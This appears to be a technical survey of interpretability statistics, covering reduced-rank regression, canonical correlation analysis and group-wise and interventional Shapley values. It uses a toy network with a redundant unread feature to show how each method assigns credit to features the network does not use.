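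In a language model, truncating a trained full-rank map can produce much more error than training a map at the lower rank. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, trained "lenses", which are linear maps that turn an intermediate activation into a prediction of the model's final token probabilities. They measured error by KL divergence, which compares whole probability distributions. In GPT-2 small, they took the learned change that a full-rank lens makes to the activations and truncated it to rank 64, which raised the error at the final layer by 54%. A lens trained at rank 64 from the start had an error within 7% of the full-rank lens's.

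The truncated lens retained only 59% of the squared size of the learned change, which suggests that the full-rank solution was not close to low rank. Training under the rank constraint found a different map with nearly the same predictions. As Pettyjohn and colleagues explain, to make the same predictions, two maps need to agree only on activations that the model actually produces, and only in ways that affect the output distribution. This kind of lens isn't quite RRR, because its low-rank part is a correction added to the original activation and its target is a distribution, but the reason for training under the constraint is the same.

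Another shortcut, principal component regression, reduces the features before fitting. It keeps the directions in which the activations vary most and regresses the outputs on those. In the example network, the top component is proportional to x₁ + x₂ + x₃. This component alone predicts 96% of the variance of x₁ + x₂, but the regression gives each of the three features a weight of 0.67, including x₃, which the network doesn't read. The activations vary most in this direction because the features share a signal, whether or not the network reads all of them.

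Wu and Pillow propose an input alignment index that measures how closely the readout follows the high-variance directions of the activations. It is 0 if the weights lie along the directions with the least variance and 1 if they lie along those with the most. The index is 0.67 for the two-output example.

### Canonical correlations in networks without noise

The saturation in the example occurs whenever the outputs are an exact linear function of the recorded activations. Every direction in output space is then also a weighted sum of features, so its canonical correlation is 1. The number of nonzero correlations still gives the rank of the readout, but their sizes carry no information. In a typical language model, the logits are a linear function of the normalised final activations, so CCA between the two would only recover a rank already known from the weights.

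Canonical correlations fall below 1 when later computation is nonlinear, when other sources add to the output, or when features are missing from the analysis. Ranking directions by correlation may then not match their importance. For example, if x₁ is unrecorded, the best prediction of x₁ + x₂ has a correlation of 0.96 with the actual value, while x₄ still predicts 0.1·x₄ perfectly. CCA therefore ranks the x₄ direction first, although it accounts for 0.2% of the output variance. Rank-1 RRR still keeps x₁ + x₂, but it gives x₃ some weight, as ordinary regression does when x₁ is missing.

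*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) explains this insensitivity to scale. Canonical correlations do not change if we replace either set of variables with an invertible linear mixture of itself, and multiplying one output by a thousand is such a mixture. The R² of a regression on many outputs, by contrast, is an average of the squared canonical correlations, weighted by the output variance each direction accounts for. With x₁ missing, this average is 0.92, and almost all of it comes from x₁ + x₂.

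### Canonical weights and loadings

A canonical weight is the coefficient of a feature in a canonical variate. A loading is the correlation between the feature and that variate. For the variates that match the example network's two outputs, they are:

| Feature | Weight, x₁ + x₂ variate | Loading, x₁ + x₂ variate | Weight, x₄ variate | Loading, x₄ variate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.47 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
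| x₂ | 0.47 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| x₃ | 0 | 0.84 | 0 | 0 |
| x₄ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The feature x₃, which the network does not use, has a weight of 0 but a loading of 0.84. A loading is the correlation between a feature and a canonical variate, so, like a feature's correlation with a single output, it can be high even when the network does not use the feature.

The size of a weight is still hard to interpret. CCA scales every variate to variance 1, so x₄ gets a larger weight than x₁ even though its weight in the readout is ten times smaller. Because the two canonical correlations are equal, the software may also return mixtures of the two variates. An equal mixture gives x₃ a loading of 0.60 instead of 0.84, but the weight of x₃ is zero in every mixture. So when all features are recorded and the readout is linear, only a zero weight across all the canonical variates is direct evidence about whether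 the readout uses a feature.

In *A toolbox for decoding BCI commands based on event-related potentials*, Reichert, Sweeney-Reed and colleagues (2024) apply CCA to brain signals recorded at the scalp to work out which letter or item a person is attending to. They warn that a channel with a high canonical weight does not necessarily resemble the variate, so they convert the weights into activation patterns, which carry the same kind of information as loadings. As with regression weights, this conversion would put x₃ back into a network's readout.

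### Estimating the directions from limited data

RRR has fewer free parameters than a full regression, but it starts from the same least-squares fit, so redundant features cause the same problems. Wu and Pillow address this with ridge-RRR, which replaces B in the first step with the ridge estimate and leaves the other steps unchanged. In their simulation of 50 input and 50 output neurons connected by weights of rank 2, the ridge penalty substantially reduced the error in the recovered weights when there were few samples.

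The simulated inputs were independent, so this test did not include redundancy. Like ordinary ridge regression, ridge-RRR gives some weight to x₃ in the example network, even though the network does not read it.

Researchers usually choose the rank by cross-validation, fitting the weights at each rank on part of the data and comparing predictions on the rest. Wu and Pillow used ten-fold cross-validation to test how well the recorded activity of 111 neurons in V1, the primary visual cortex, predicted that of 37 neurons in V2, an area that receives much of its input from V1. Without a penalty, prediction was best at rank 4. With a ridge penalty, prediction was better at every rank and kept improving up to rank 7. Both analyses used the same neurons, so the best rank depends on how well the method limits the effect of noise as well as on how many dimensions the two areas share.

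Some researchers choose the smallest rank whose performance is within one standard error of the best. This rule makes estimates more stable across data splits, but it discards directions that predict little variance. With a noisy recording of the two-output network, it could easily drop x₄.

A rank chosen for prediction may also differ from the number of dimensions through which a network produces its behaviour. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compared two estimates of dimensionality for GPT-2 on questions that test truthfulness. Partial least squares, which finds the directions of activation that covary most with a label, did best with three dimensions. The other method searched for a subspace that would flip the model's prediction when its contents were swapped between a correct and an incorrect example, and it did best with five. The paper treats the two results as broadly consistent,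 but argues that only the swapping method bounds the number of causally involved dimensions.

CCA can report perfect correlations between unrelated data. With five inputs, four linearly independent features can fit any output exactly, even random numbers, so every canonical correlation is 1. Kornblith and colleagues proved a general version in 2019. If a similarity measure is unchanged by invertible linear mixing, it gives the same score to every set of features that has at least as many features as there are inputs and spans every possible pattern over those inputs. Some image networks had layers with more neurons than there were training images, so even the whole training set was too small to avoid this problem. It can also easily arise with SAE dictionaries that have tens of thousands of latents.

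A correlation of 1 in the fitting data can come from an exact linear readout or from having too few inputs. Testing on new inputs distinguishes the two, because the correlation stays at 1 only if the readout is exact.

To stabilise CCA when features are nearly collinear, the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) recommends a ridge version. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) first reduces each side to its highest-variance directions, typically enough to retain 99% of the variance, and then applies CCA. This removes low-variance directions that may be mostly noise, but a strong reduction repeats the error of principal component regression. In the example network, keeping the top two components retains 89% of the activation variance and gives x₁, x₂ and x₃ equal canonical weights.

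Kornblith and colleagues proposed replacing CCA with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether inputs that are similar in one representation are also similar in another. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) found that, without a correction, CKA is also inflated when features outnumber inputs. CKA gives one score for a pair of representations and no weights for individual features, so it can't replace CCA for finding which features a readout uses.

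### Uses on a network's own outputs

Few studies apply CCA between a network's activations and its outputs. Machine learning researchers mainly use CCA to compare two representations, such as the same layer in two networks or two layers in one. *Representation Selection via Cross-Model Agreement using Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2026) describes this diagnostic role and extends it to transforming and selecting representations. A high correlation in such a comparison means that two sets of activations share information, but it doesn't show how a network uses that information.

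In one early exception, Raghu and colleagues measured the similarity between the layers of an image classifier and its logits for five classes: a fire truck and two pairs of similar-looking dog breeds. The fire truck logit became predictable at earlier layers than the dog logits did, and the two breeds in each pair had nearly identical curves. For a single logit, this similarity amounts to how well a linear regression can predict the logit from each layer. Every logit depends on the early layers through nonlinear steps that a linear fit cannot capture, so a low score at an early layer doesn't mean that the network makes little use of that layer.

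In a separate experiment, they found the directions shared by two networks trained from different random starting points, then restricted a layer of one network to its top shared directions. With only the top 25 directions, the network classified images almost as accurately as with all 512 dimensions. When they restricted the layer further to 100 individual neurons, the network was less accurate than with the top 20 directions, which suggests that each direction was spread over at least five neurons on average. These results are good evidence that a small subspace was enough for the task. They don't show that the network used every feature contributing to that subspace, because a feature present in both networks can contribute to a shared direction even if it is unused.

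Jin and Jia (2025), in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, came closer to addressing whether a network uses the features it encodes. They trained a recurrent network to navigate mazes and compared its 128 hidden units with 441-pixel images of the paths it took. The first ten canonical correlations all exceeded 0.8. An agent's actions produce its path, but the path also determines what the agent observes next, so activity that merely tracked the path would correlate with it too.

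Jin and Jia therefore disrupted the most informative dimensions, which doubled the length of the agent's paths and halved its success rate. When they randomised the other dimensions instead, the agent could still navigate relatively well. These results support a causal role for the selected dimensions. But Jin and Jia sometimes selected dimensions by variance or gradients instead of canonical correlations, so the experiment provides weaker evidence about CCA than about the selected dimensions.

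El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) compared probes instead of activations in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*. They trained one probe to predict the true number of objects in an image and another to predict the number that a vision-language model would answer. Both probes used the same hidden states, so running CCA on those states would have compared a set of variables with itself. They instead computed canonical correlations between the subspaces spanned by the two probes' weights. The overlap was close to zero for nonlinear probes and limited for linear ones. They interpret this as a misalignment between the model's information about the count and its answer.

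Redundancy may also explain some of this gap. In the example network, the best probe for the signal z weights x₁, x₂ and x₃ equally, while the readout of x₁ + x₂ uses only two of them. The two weight vectors have an overlap of 0.82, but their predictions correlate at 0.98. If two features were exact duplicates, one probe could use the first and another the second, and their predictions would be identical even though their weights had zero overlap. Weight overlap does not reflect how the activations covary, so it should be read alongside the correlation between the probes' predictions.

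El-Shangiti and colleagues also moved one model's activations from the probe's direction for the model's original answer toward its direction for the correct count. On the dataset with the largest gain, accuracy rose from about 27% to 46%, while random directions did not help. The probe's directions can therefore influence the answer, but the experiment did not test whether the model normally relies on them. The intervention also used the correct count to choose each direction.

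### Communication subspaces

Neuroscientists use RRR and CCA mostly to study pairs of brain areas. The few directions of activity in one area that predict activity in another are called a communication subspace. Wu and Pillow call this term misleading because it implies the method measures signals travelling from the first area to the second. The same correlations could arise if a third area drives both, or if signals travel in the opposite direction. *Machine Learning Methods for Studying Latent Neural Activity Dynamics* (Kong, Deng and colleagues, 2026) also lists causal links and the direction of communication among the field's open problems.

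In an artificial network's forward pass, computation runs from earlier layers to later ones, so a later layer cannot influence an earlier one. A correlation can still come from a common cause, as when x₃ is a proxy for an unrecorded x₁.

The directions found also depend on how the researcher prepares the data. Wu and Pillow note that the original analysis of the V1 and V2 recording removed each neuron's average response to the stimulus and fitted every stimulus condition separately. The rank can be low within each condition but much higher across all of them, because different conditions may use different directions. Similarly, a language model analysed on one narrow kind of prompt can show a low rank even if the rank across many kinds of prompt is much higher.

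RRR can also relate a language model's activations to brain activity. In *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, Paris and Finn (2026) used activations from GPT-2, Llama 3 8B and other models to predict the brain responses of people listening to stories or watching a film. Two datasets came from electrodes inside the skull and one from functional MRI. For each dataset, they used ridge-RRR to find a subspace of the model's activations, projected the activations onto it and fitted a new regression to the brain data. They looked for the smallest rank at which prediction reached 99% of its maximum for both well-predicted and poorly predicted recording sites.

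Between 1% and 3% of the model's dimensions were enough. On the podcast dataset the average was 20 dimensions, and the low-rank fits often predicted held-out data better than the full regression did. Matching that performance generally took hundreds of principal components of the activations. Subspaces learned from some participants also worked for others, but they transferred less fully between datasets.

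The low rank could mean that the model and the brain share only a few dimensions of information, or that the recordings are too coarse to reveal more. Paris and Finn leave the question open. Either way, the outputs in this regression are brain responses, not the language model's own outputs, so how well a direction predicts them does not show how much it affects the model's next token.

A subspace can predict a variable that the model does not represent, and Paris and Finn give a clear example. Their RRR subspace predicted the volume of the speech better than an equally large set of principal components did, even though the models had received only the transcript. The subspace presumably contains properties of the text that tend to accompany louder or quieter speech.

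## How do group-wise Shapley values divide credit among redundant features?

Dropping features from the regression one at a time leaves 0.69 of the example network's R² unassigned. The Shapley value also assigns this shared part, so the credit adds up to the full R². Credit can be assigned to single features or to whole groups, and this choice changes the resulting credit when features are redundant.

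### The formula and its axioms

In game theory, a cooperative game consists of a set of players and a value function v, which assigns a worth to every coalition (any subset of the players). The empty coalition is worth zero. Suppose the players join one at a time in some order, each adding to the worth of those already present. A player's Shapley value is the average of what it adds over all possible orders. For n players, it is

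φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain player i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before player i.

No other rule satisfies all four of these axioms:

- Efficiency: the players' values sum to the worth of the full coalition.
- Symmetry: two players that add the same amount to every coalition get the same value.
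- Dummy: a player that adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- Additivity: if one game is the sum of two others, each player's value in it is the sum of its values in those two.

To divide credit for predicting a network's output, we can let v(S) be the R² of a regression on the features in S, refitted for every coalition S. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) traces this choice to papers from 1987 and 2001. This value function is observational because it uses only recorded activations, whereas an interventional one changes the features.

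When there are several outputs, the axioms require a separate calculation for each. *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction* (Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues, 2026) proves that any rule that mixes credit across outputs breaks at least one axiom. A researcher can still combine the outputs into one number first, such as total explained variance, but then an output like 0.1·x₄ again contributes almost nothing to that number.

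### Groups as players

*groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) divides the features into non-overlapping groups and applies the same formula with groups as the players. A coalition contains every feature in its groups. Jullum and colleagues explain single predictions, so their value function is the expected prediction given the values of the coalition's features. The formula works equally well with R² as the value function.

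For the example network, let the groups be {x₁, x₂}, {x₃} and {x₄}. The coalitions have these values:

| Coalition | R² |
|---|---|
| {x₁, x₂} | 0.82 |
| {x₃} | 0.58 |
| {x₄} | 0.18 |
| {x₁, x₂} and {x₃} | 0.82 |
| {x₁, x₂} and {x₄} | 1 |
| {x₃} and {x₄} | 0.76 |
| All three | 1 |

Because x₄ is independent of the others, it adds 0.18 to every coalition, which makes its Shapley value 0.18. The group {x₁, x₂} adds 0.82 when it joins before x₃ and 0.24 when it joins after. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so the group's value is the average, 0.53. The feature x₃ adds 0.58 when it joins before the group and nothing when it joins after, so its value is 0.29. The three values sum to 1.

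The network does not use x₃, but x₃ still gets credit because it can replace the other two features in a regression that omits them. The dummy axiom does not apply because it covers only players that add nothing to any coalition.

When the players are single features, x₃ joins before both x₁ and x₂ in a third of the orders and adds 0.58. In another third it joins between them and adds 0.02, and in the rest it joins after both and adds nothing. Its Shapley value is the average of these, 0.20. By symmetry x₁ and x₂ get 0.31 each, and x₄ still gets 0.18.

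### Why a group's value is not the sum of its members' values

Together, x₁ and x₂ get 0.62 as separate players but only 0.53 as a group, because grouping them raises the share of orders in which x₃ joins first from a third to a half. In a redundant block, the first feature to join gets most of the credit, so information held by more players gets more credit in total.

Kumar and colleagues show this with an exact copy. Suppose a model has features A and B. The Shapley value of B is half of what B is worth alone plus half of what it adds to A. After someone adds a copy of B, the two copies together get two thirds of what B is worth alone plus one third of what it adds to A. If A and B overlap, B is worth more alone than it adds to A, so copying B raises the copies' combined credit and lowers A's. *What makes you unique?* (2021) derives the same shift for a measure of how well variables single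 out one record in a dataset.

Jullum and colleagues prove that a group's value equals the sum of its members' values if the groups are statistically independent and the model is a sum of separate functions, one per group. In the example, {x₁, x₂, x₃} and {x₄} meet both conditions, so the block {x₁, x₂, x₃} is worth 0.82 whether we value it as a group or add up its members' values. Separating x₃ from x₁ and x₂ breaks the independence condition.

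They also simulated ten normally distributed features in three or five groups. For linear models, the gap between the two calculations grew as the correlation between features rose. When they fixed the correlation within groups at 0.87, the gap was small if the correlation between groups was weak. They also report a large gap for a nonlinear model with interactions between pairs of features in different groups, even when all the features were independent. This is hard to explain, because with independent features the Shapley value splits a pair's joint effect equally between its two members whether or not they belong to larger groups, so the two calculations should agree. Error in the simulated expectations may be the cause.

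Because Shapley values split joint effects equally, they also cannot distinguish redundancy from synergy, where features are informative only in combination. Enouen and Liu (2025) prove this in *InstaSHAP*. For example, if two features are exact copies and either one predicts the output perfectly, each gets 0.5. If the output is the product of two independent features with mean zero, neither feature alone predicts any of the output's variance, but a nonlinear regression on both predicts all of it, so each also gets 0.5. The coalition values distinguish the two cases, so they are worth reporting alongside the Shapley values.

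### How copies dilute credit

Each feature's share of the credit shrinks as its redundant block grows. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) proves the simplest case for training examples, and the same argument applies to features. If a cluster of n interchangeable players adds value u as soon as any one of them joins, each gets u/n, because each has a 1/n chance of being the first of them to join.

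The features in the example network are only partly interchangeable, but the effect is similar. Suppose we add more features like x₃, each equal to z plus its own private noise, and the network reads none of them. The readout does not change, but the credit does:

| Unread features added | x₁ | x₃ | x₄ | {x₁, x₂} as one player | Whole redundant block as one player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
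| 1 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.82 |

With five extra features, x₁ falls below x₄, although the network gives both the same weight. The six unread features together now get 0.49, while x₁ and x₂ together get 0.33. *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* (Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem in practice. Features that carry a lot of information about the output can fall to the bottom of a ranking because they share that information with many others, while less informative independent features move up.

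Grouping x₁ and x₂ does not prevent the dilution, because the other features redundant with them are still separate players. A group avoids dilution only if it contains the whole redundant block. Its members then enter the coalition together, so they don't split the credit, and nothing outside the group can replace them. The 0.82 is therefore stable, but like the block's unique R², it doesn't show which members the network uses.

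### Choosing the groups

Jullum and colleagues suggest grouping features by type or by statistical dependence. In a car insurance example, they grouped 23 features by type into personal information, track record and details of the car. For a language model, a researcher might similarly group SAE latents by the concept they seem to encode. Jullum and colleagues say that there is no gold standard for grouping, and that comparing several groupings can help.

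Grouping by dependence usually means clustering features that correlate strongly. In the example network, each pair of x₁, x₂ and x₃ correlates at 0.8, so the correlations give no reason to separate x₃ from the other two. A researcher would already need to know the readout to choose the groups {x₁, x₂} and {x₃}.

Correlation can also miss nonlinear dependence. Miroshnikov and colleagues simulated seven variables in three independent groups. In the largest group, one variable was uniformly distributed and the others were noisy versions of its square, its sine and half its value. Clustering by correlation joined only two of the seven variables. At the same cut-off, clustering by the maximal information coefficient, which also detects nonlinear dependence, recovered all three groups. Missing nonlinear dependence matters little if the readout is linear and the value function is the R² of a linear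 regression, because only linear correlation then lets one feature replace another. It matters more when a nonlinear model makes the predictions.

Researchers who want values for both groups and single features can use the Owen value. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) describes it as a Shapley value that uses only the orders in which each group's members join consecutively. The Winter value extends it to groups within groups. *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* (2026) uses the fact that the Owen values of a group's members sum to the group's Shapley value.

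The Owen values of the example network depend heavily on the grouping:

| Features grouped together | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| x₂ and x₃ | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| x₁, x₂ and x₃ | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

Grouping x₁ and x₂, the two features the network reads, gives the unread x₃ more credit than either of them. Grouping x₂ with x₃ gives x₁ much more credit than x₂, even though x₁ and x₂ have identical roles in the network. This is consistent with the Owen value's axioms. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (Zhou, Xiao and Weng, 2026) gives a version in which symmetry applies only to features within the same group.

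Zhou and colleagues studied this dependence in image classifiers, where the features are pixels. The standard software divides an image into rectangles, which can cut through objects or merge them with the background. Groups that followed the edges of objects gave more precise attributions. The latents of a sparse autoencoder lack the visible layout that helps to define groups of pixels.

### Sampling the orders

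Twenty players can form more than a million coalitions, and each coalition needs its own regression. Jullum and colleagues calculate that replacing 50 features with five groups reduces the computation by a factor of more than 10¹³. Owen values require more computation than group values but far less than a full Shapley calculation. Under a formula from Miroshnikov and colleagues, the computation for a feature in one of five groups of ten is on the order of 2¹⁵ instead of 2⁵⁰.

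When there are still too many players, researchers usually average over a random sample of orders. *Efficient Shapley Performance Attribution for Least-Squares Regression* (Bell, Devanathan and Boyd, 2024) makes this much faster for R². The method first compresses the data into a square table with one row per feature. A single matrix factorisation then gives all the regressions along one order, from the first feature alone to the full set. In a test with 100 correlated features, 100,000 data points for fitting and another 100,000 for testing, one order took 67 milliseconds, compared with 33 seconds for the direct method.

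The spread of results across orders gives an estimate of the remaining error, so the program can stop once that estimate is small enough. Bell and colleagues also pair each sampled order with its reverse. A feature that joins early in one order joins late in the other, so averaging the two removes much of the variation. For the three groups in the example network, any order and its reverse give the exact values. In Bell and colleagues' experiments, pairing often more than doubled the speed of convergence, but it helped little when features were so redundant that they were nearly linear combinations of one another.

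The computation needed for each order also grows with the cube of the number of features. A dictionary of 16,000 SAE latents would need about four million times as much as a set of 100 features, so some grouping or preselection is hard to avoid.

Sampling more orders does not correct errors in the R² values. Bell and colleagues give a small example with three features, 50 data points for fitting and 50 for testing. The third feature has a true weight of 0.1, but its Shapley value is −0.14 because on its own it predicted the test data worse than a constant. Under the distribution that generated the data, this feature alone would predict about 19% of the output's variance, so the negative value comes from the particular samples drawn.

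### Conditional permutation of features and blocks

Shapley values divide credit, but they do not test whether a feature adds anything to the others. Conditional permutation importance does. Chamma, Engemann and Thirion (2023), in *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations*, describe a version that works with any predictor:

1. Fit a model that predicts the output from all the features.
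2. On separate test data, predict the feature of interest from the other features. Its residual is the part that they cannot predict.
3. Shuffle the residuals across inputs and add them back to the predicted part.
4. Give the altered feature to the model, with the others unchanged, and measure how much the squared error rises.

Dividing the average rise by its standard deviation gives a test statistic, and from this a p-value.

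Ordinary permutation importance instead shuffles the whole feature, which leads to false positives when features correlate. With limited training data, a fitted model usually gives an irrelevant feature a small weight, whose effect is partly offset by errors in the weights of correlated features. Shuffling destroys this offset and changes the prediction error. Chamma and colleagues show for linear models that more test data does not remove the problem.

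For a linear model with the correct weights, the expected rise in squared error is exactly twice the variance that a regression loses when it drops the feature and refits. The method therefore gives x₃ a score of zero, unlike the Shapley value. But it also gives low scores to features that the network reads if others can predict them. The table shows the rise as a share of the output's variance, for the usual private noise and for much less noise:

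| Feature or group | Noise variance 0.25 | Noise variance 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.13 | 0.006 |
| x₃ | 0 | 0 |
| x₄ | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| {x₁, x₂} | 0.47 | 0.02 |
| {x₁, x₂, x₃} | 1.64 | 1.60 |

When the three features are nearly identical, the score of x₁ almost disappears, although its readout weight is still 1. Chamma, Thirion and Engemann (2023) address this problem in *Variable Importance in High-Dimensional Settings Requires Grouping*. They argue that high correlation cancels the conditional importance of single variables, and that grouping restores some of the power to detect them. Their block version shuffles the residuals of a whole group together. The table supports this argument only for a group that contains the entire redundant block. The score of {x₁, x₂} also collapses because x₃ is outside the group.

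Chamma and colleagues tested the block method on 1,000 simulated data points with 50 variables in ten groups of five. Variables in the same group correlated at 0.8, and correlations between groups ranged from 0 to 0.8. The outcome depended on one variable in each of the first five groups. With a neural network as the predictor, the method ranked the groups well and kept the false positive rate at the intended 5% in all settings. Ordinary permutation of the groups ranked them about as well, but produced too many false positives when the groups correlated strongly. Methods that scored each group by how well it predicted the outcome alone had trouble ranking correlated groups.

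In this experiment, a group is important if at least one of its variables affects the outcome. Four of the five variables in every important group had no effect, much like x₃, so a significant result shows only that at least one variable in the group affects the outcome.

Chamma and colleagues also used the method to predict age from brain scans and social data for 8,357 people in the UK Biobank, with groups taken from an earlier study. After they removed the non-significant groups, the model predicted about as well as before, with an R² of 0.8 and an average error of 2.9 years. The true set of relevant groups is unknown, so this result confirms only that the remaining groups were enough for prediction. They caution that results may be poor when the groups do not match how importance is distributed, for example when every group contains some important variables.

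### Taking the minimum instead of the average

*MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) keeps the Shapley framework but scores each feature by its minimum contribution across orders instead of its average. A feature then scores above zero only if it adds something in every order. Its example is a chain in which X₁ affects X₂, X₂ affects X₃, and only X₃ affects the outcome directly. Each step adds independent noise of variance 1. The Shapley values, in units of explained variance, are 2/6, 5/6 and 11/6, so the first two features get credit although they add nothing once X₃ is known. The minimums are 0, 0 and 1.

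In the example network, the minimums are 0.07 for x₁ and x₂, 0 for x₃ and 0.18 for x₄, which equal the R² lost when each feature is dropped. Zheng and Raskutti prove more generally that a feature's minimum is zero exactly when it adds nothing to the set of all other features, provided that a feature adding nothing to one coalition also adds nothing to any larger one. They call this condition null monotonicity.

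With unlimited data, MinShap finds the same redundant features as a regression that leaves out each feature in turn, but it may estimate them better from limited data. The algorithm samples orders in which to add the features, refits a model at each step and keeps a feature only if its smallest contribution exceeds a threshold based on sampling error. Zheng and Raskutti compared it with leave-one-out regression, the lasso and another test of conditional dependence on four simulated models, using 20 features, 3,000 data points and 50 orders. MinShap was more accurate overall. It also selected more consistent sets of features than leave-one-out regression. On the linear model with interactions, an average of 98% of the features selected in either of two MinShap runs were selected in both, compared with 71% for leave-one-out regression.

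Some of this advantage comes from repeated fitting. When Zheng and Raskutti repeated leave-one-out regression on many random halves of the data and kept the features it selected most often, it matched MinShap on three of the four models, although it took much longer. With only 1,000 data points, sampling more orders caused MinShap to miss more relevant features, since each additional noisy estimate can lower the minimum. The simulations are also a limited test of redundancy. In three of the four models, they specified correlations only between features that affected the outcome, so there was no equivalent of x₃.

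Near-duplicates are a problem for the minimum, as they are for conditional permutation. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ were identical, all three would score zero, and a researcher who removed every zero-scoring feature would lose the whole signal. Treating the block as one player avoids this, because the block's minimum is 0.82.

The minimum can also miss a feature when null monotonicity fails. In the earlier example where the output is a − 0.8b, feature b predicts nothing alone but adds 0.64 to the R² once a is present. Its minimum is zero even though the network uses it, while its ordinary Shapley value is 0.32. Zheng and Raskutti assume that such exact cancellations don't occur. They also outline a version for SAE latents that sets all latents outside a coalition to zero, and argue that null monotonicity should hold approximately if the latents' effects are nearly additive. Ma and colleagues found interactions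 between latents, which suggests that this approximation may often be rough.

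## When do Shapley values credit features the network does not use?

The unread feature x₃ has received Shapley credit in every calculation that treated it as a player and averaged over orders. This credit comes from the value function, not the Shapley formula. We valued each coalition by its R², which measures how well the coalition predicts the output, and x₃ predicts the output well. If we instead value a coalition by how its features change the output when they vary independently of the rest, x₃ adds nothing to any coalition. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of credit-assignment methods, describes the value function as often the most consequential choice in a Shapley analysis and notes that these two kinds of value function agree only when the features are independent.

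### Two ways to fill in the missing features

Most of the literature explains single predictions. Let f be the function that turns features into an output, and let x be the features on one particular input. The worth of a coalition S should be the output when we have only the features in S, but f needs a value for every feature. There are two common ways to supply the rest:

- Observational (or conditional): v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. This averages the output over inputs on which the coalition's features take their observed values, so the other features keep their usual relationship to them.
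- Interventional (or marginal): v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]. This fixes the coalition's features and draws all the others from unrelated inputs, which breaks the correlation between the two sets. The features outside the coalition stay correlated with one another.

For the example network, we assume normally distributed features and an input with every feature one unit above its mean. As in the first section, observing x₃ at this value raises the expected output by 1.6, but setting x₃ to this value does not change it. Averaging each feature's contribution over all orders gives observational Shapley values of 0.72, 0.72, 0.56 and 1 for the four features, and interventional values of 1, 1, 0 and 1. Both sets sum to 3, the amount by which the output exceeds its mean.

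For any linear readout, the interventional Shapley value of feature k is wₖ times xₖ minus its mean, or wₖ(xₖ − E[xₖ]). Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) derived this formula for independent features in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) point out in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that it also holds for interventional values when features are correlated.

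We can value features over many inputs by taking the variance of v(S) across inputs as a share of the output's variance. With normally distributed features and a linear readout, the observational version is the R² from the previous section. The interventional version is the variance of the coalition's own weighted sum divided by the output's variance. For example, x₁ alone has a variance of 1.25, or 0.23 of the output's variance, while x₁ + x₂ has a variance of 4.5, or 0.82.

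| Value function | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observational | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Interventional | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.18 |

With the groups {x₁, x₂}, {x₃} and {x₄} as players, the interventional values are 0.82, 0 and 0.18, compared with 0.53, 0.29 and 0.18 before. The value of {x₁, x₂} now equals the sum of its members' values. Adding more unread copies of z leaves every value unchanged, so the dilution described earlier does not occur.

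Both properties follow from a simple formula. In this variance game with a linear readout, the credit of feature k is

φₖ = wₖ · Cov(xₖ, y) / Var(y)

This credit is the covariance from the first section multiplied by the readout weight, so it is zero for x₃, whose weight is zero. But a feature the network uses can also have zero credit. In the output a − 0.8b, feature b has zero covariance with the output, so its interventional credit is zero. This happens in the variance game because the variation that b adds on its own exactly balances the variation it cancels in a. For single inputs, b's credit is −0.8 times its deviation from the mean, which shows that the network uses it.

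### Credit for features the model never reads

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) objects to observational Shapley values with a two-feature example. Both features are 0 or 1 with equal probability and always have the same value, and the model returns the first. When both are 1, the output is 0.5 above its average. The observational values split this equally, giving each feature 0.25. The interventional values give 0.5 to the feature that the model returns and 0 to the other.

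Their argument rests on the difference between observing a variable and setting it. An object's properties may influence one another in unknown ways, but the numbers fed into the algorithm influence only its output. Setting some of these numbers therefore leaves the others unchanged, so the correct way to average over the others is to draw them without conditioning on the ones that were set, which requires no causal model of the outside world.

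*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) states the same requirement as an axiom about the model, under which a feature that never changes the model's output must get zero credit. The ordinary dummy axiom does not guarantee this, as the credit for x₃ showed. Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a lasso to predict diabetes progression in 442 patients from ten measurements. The model used three of the measurements, but the observational method also gave nonzero credit to the other seven.

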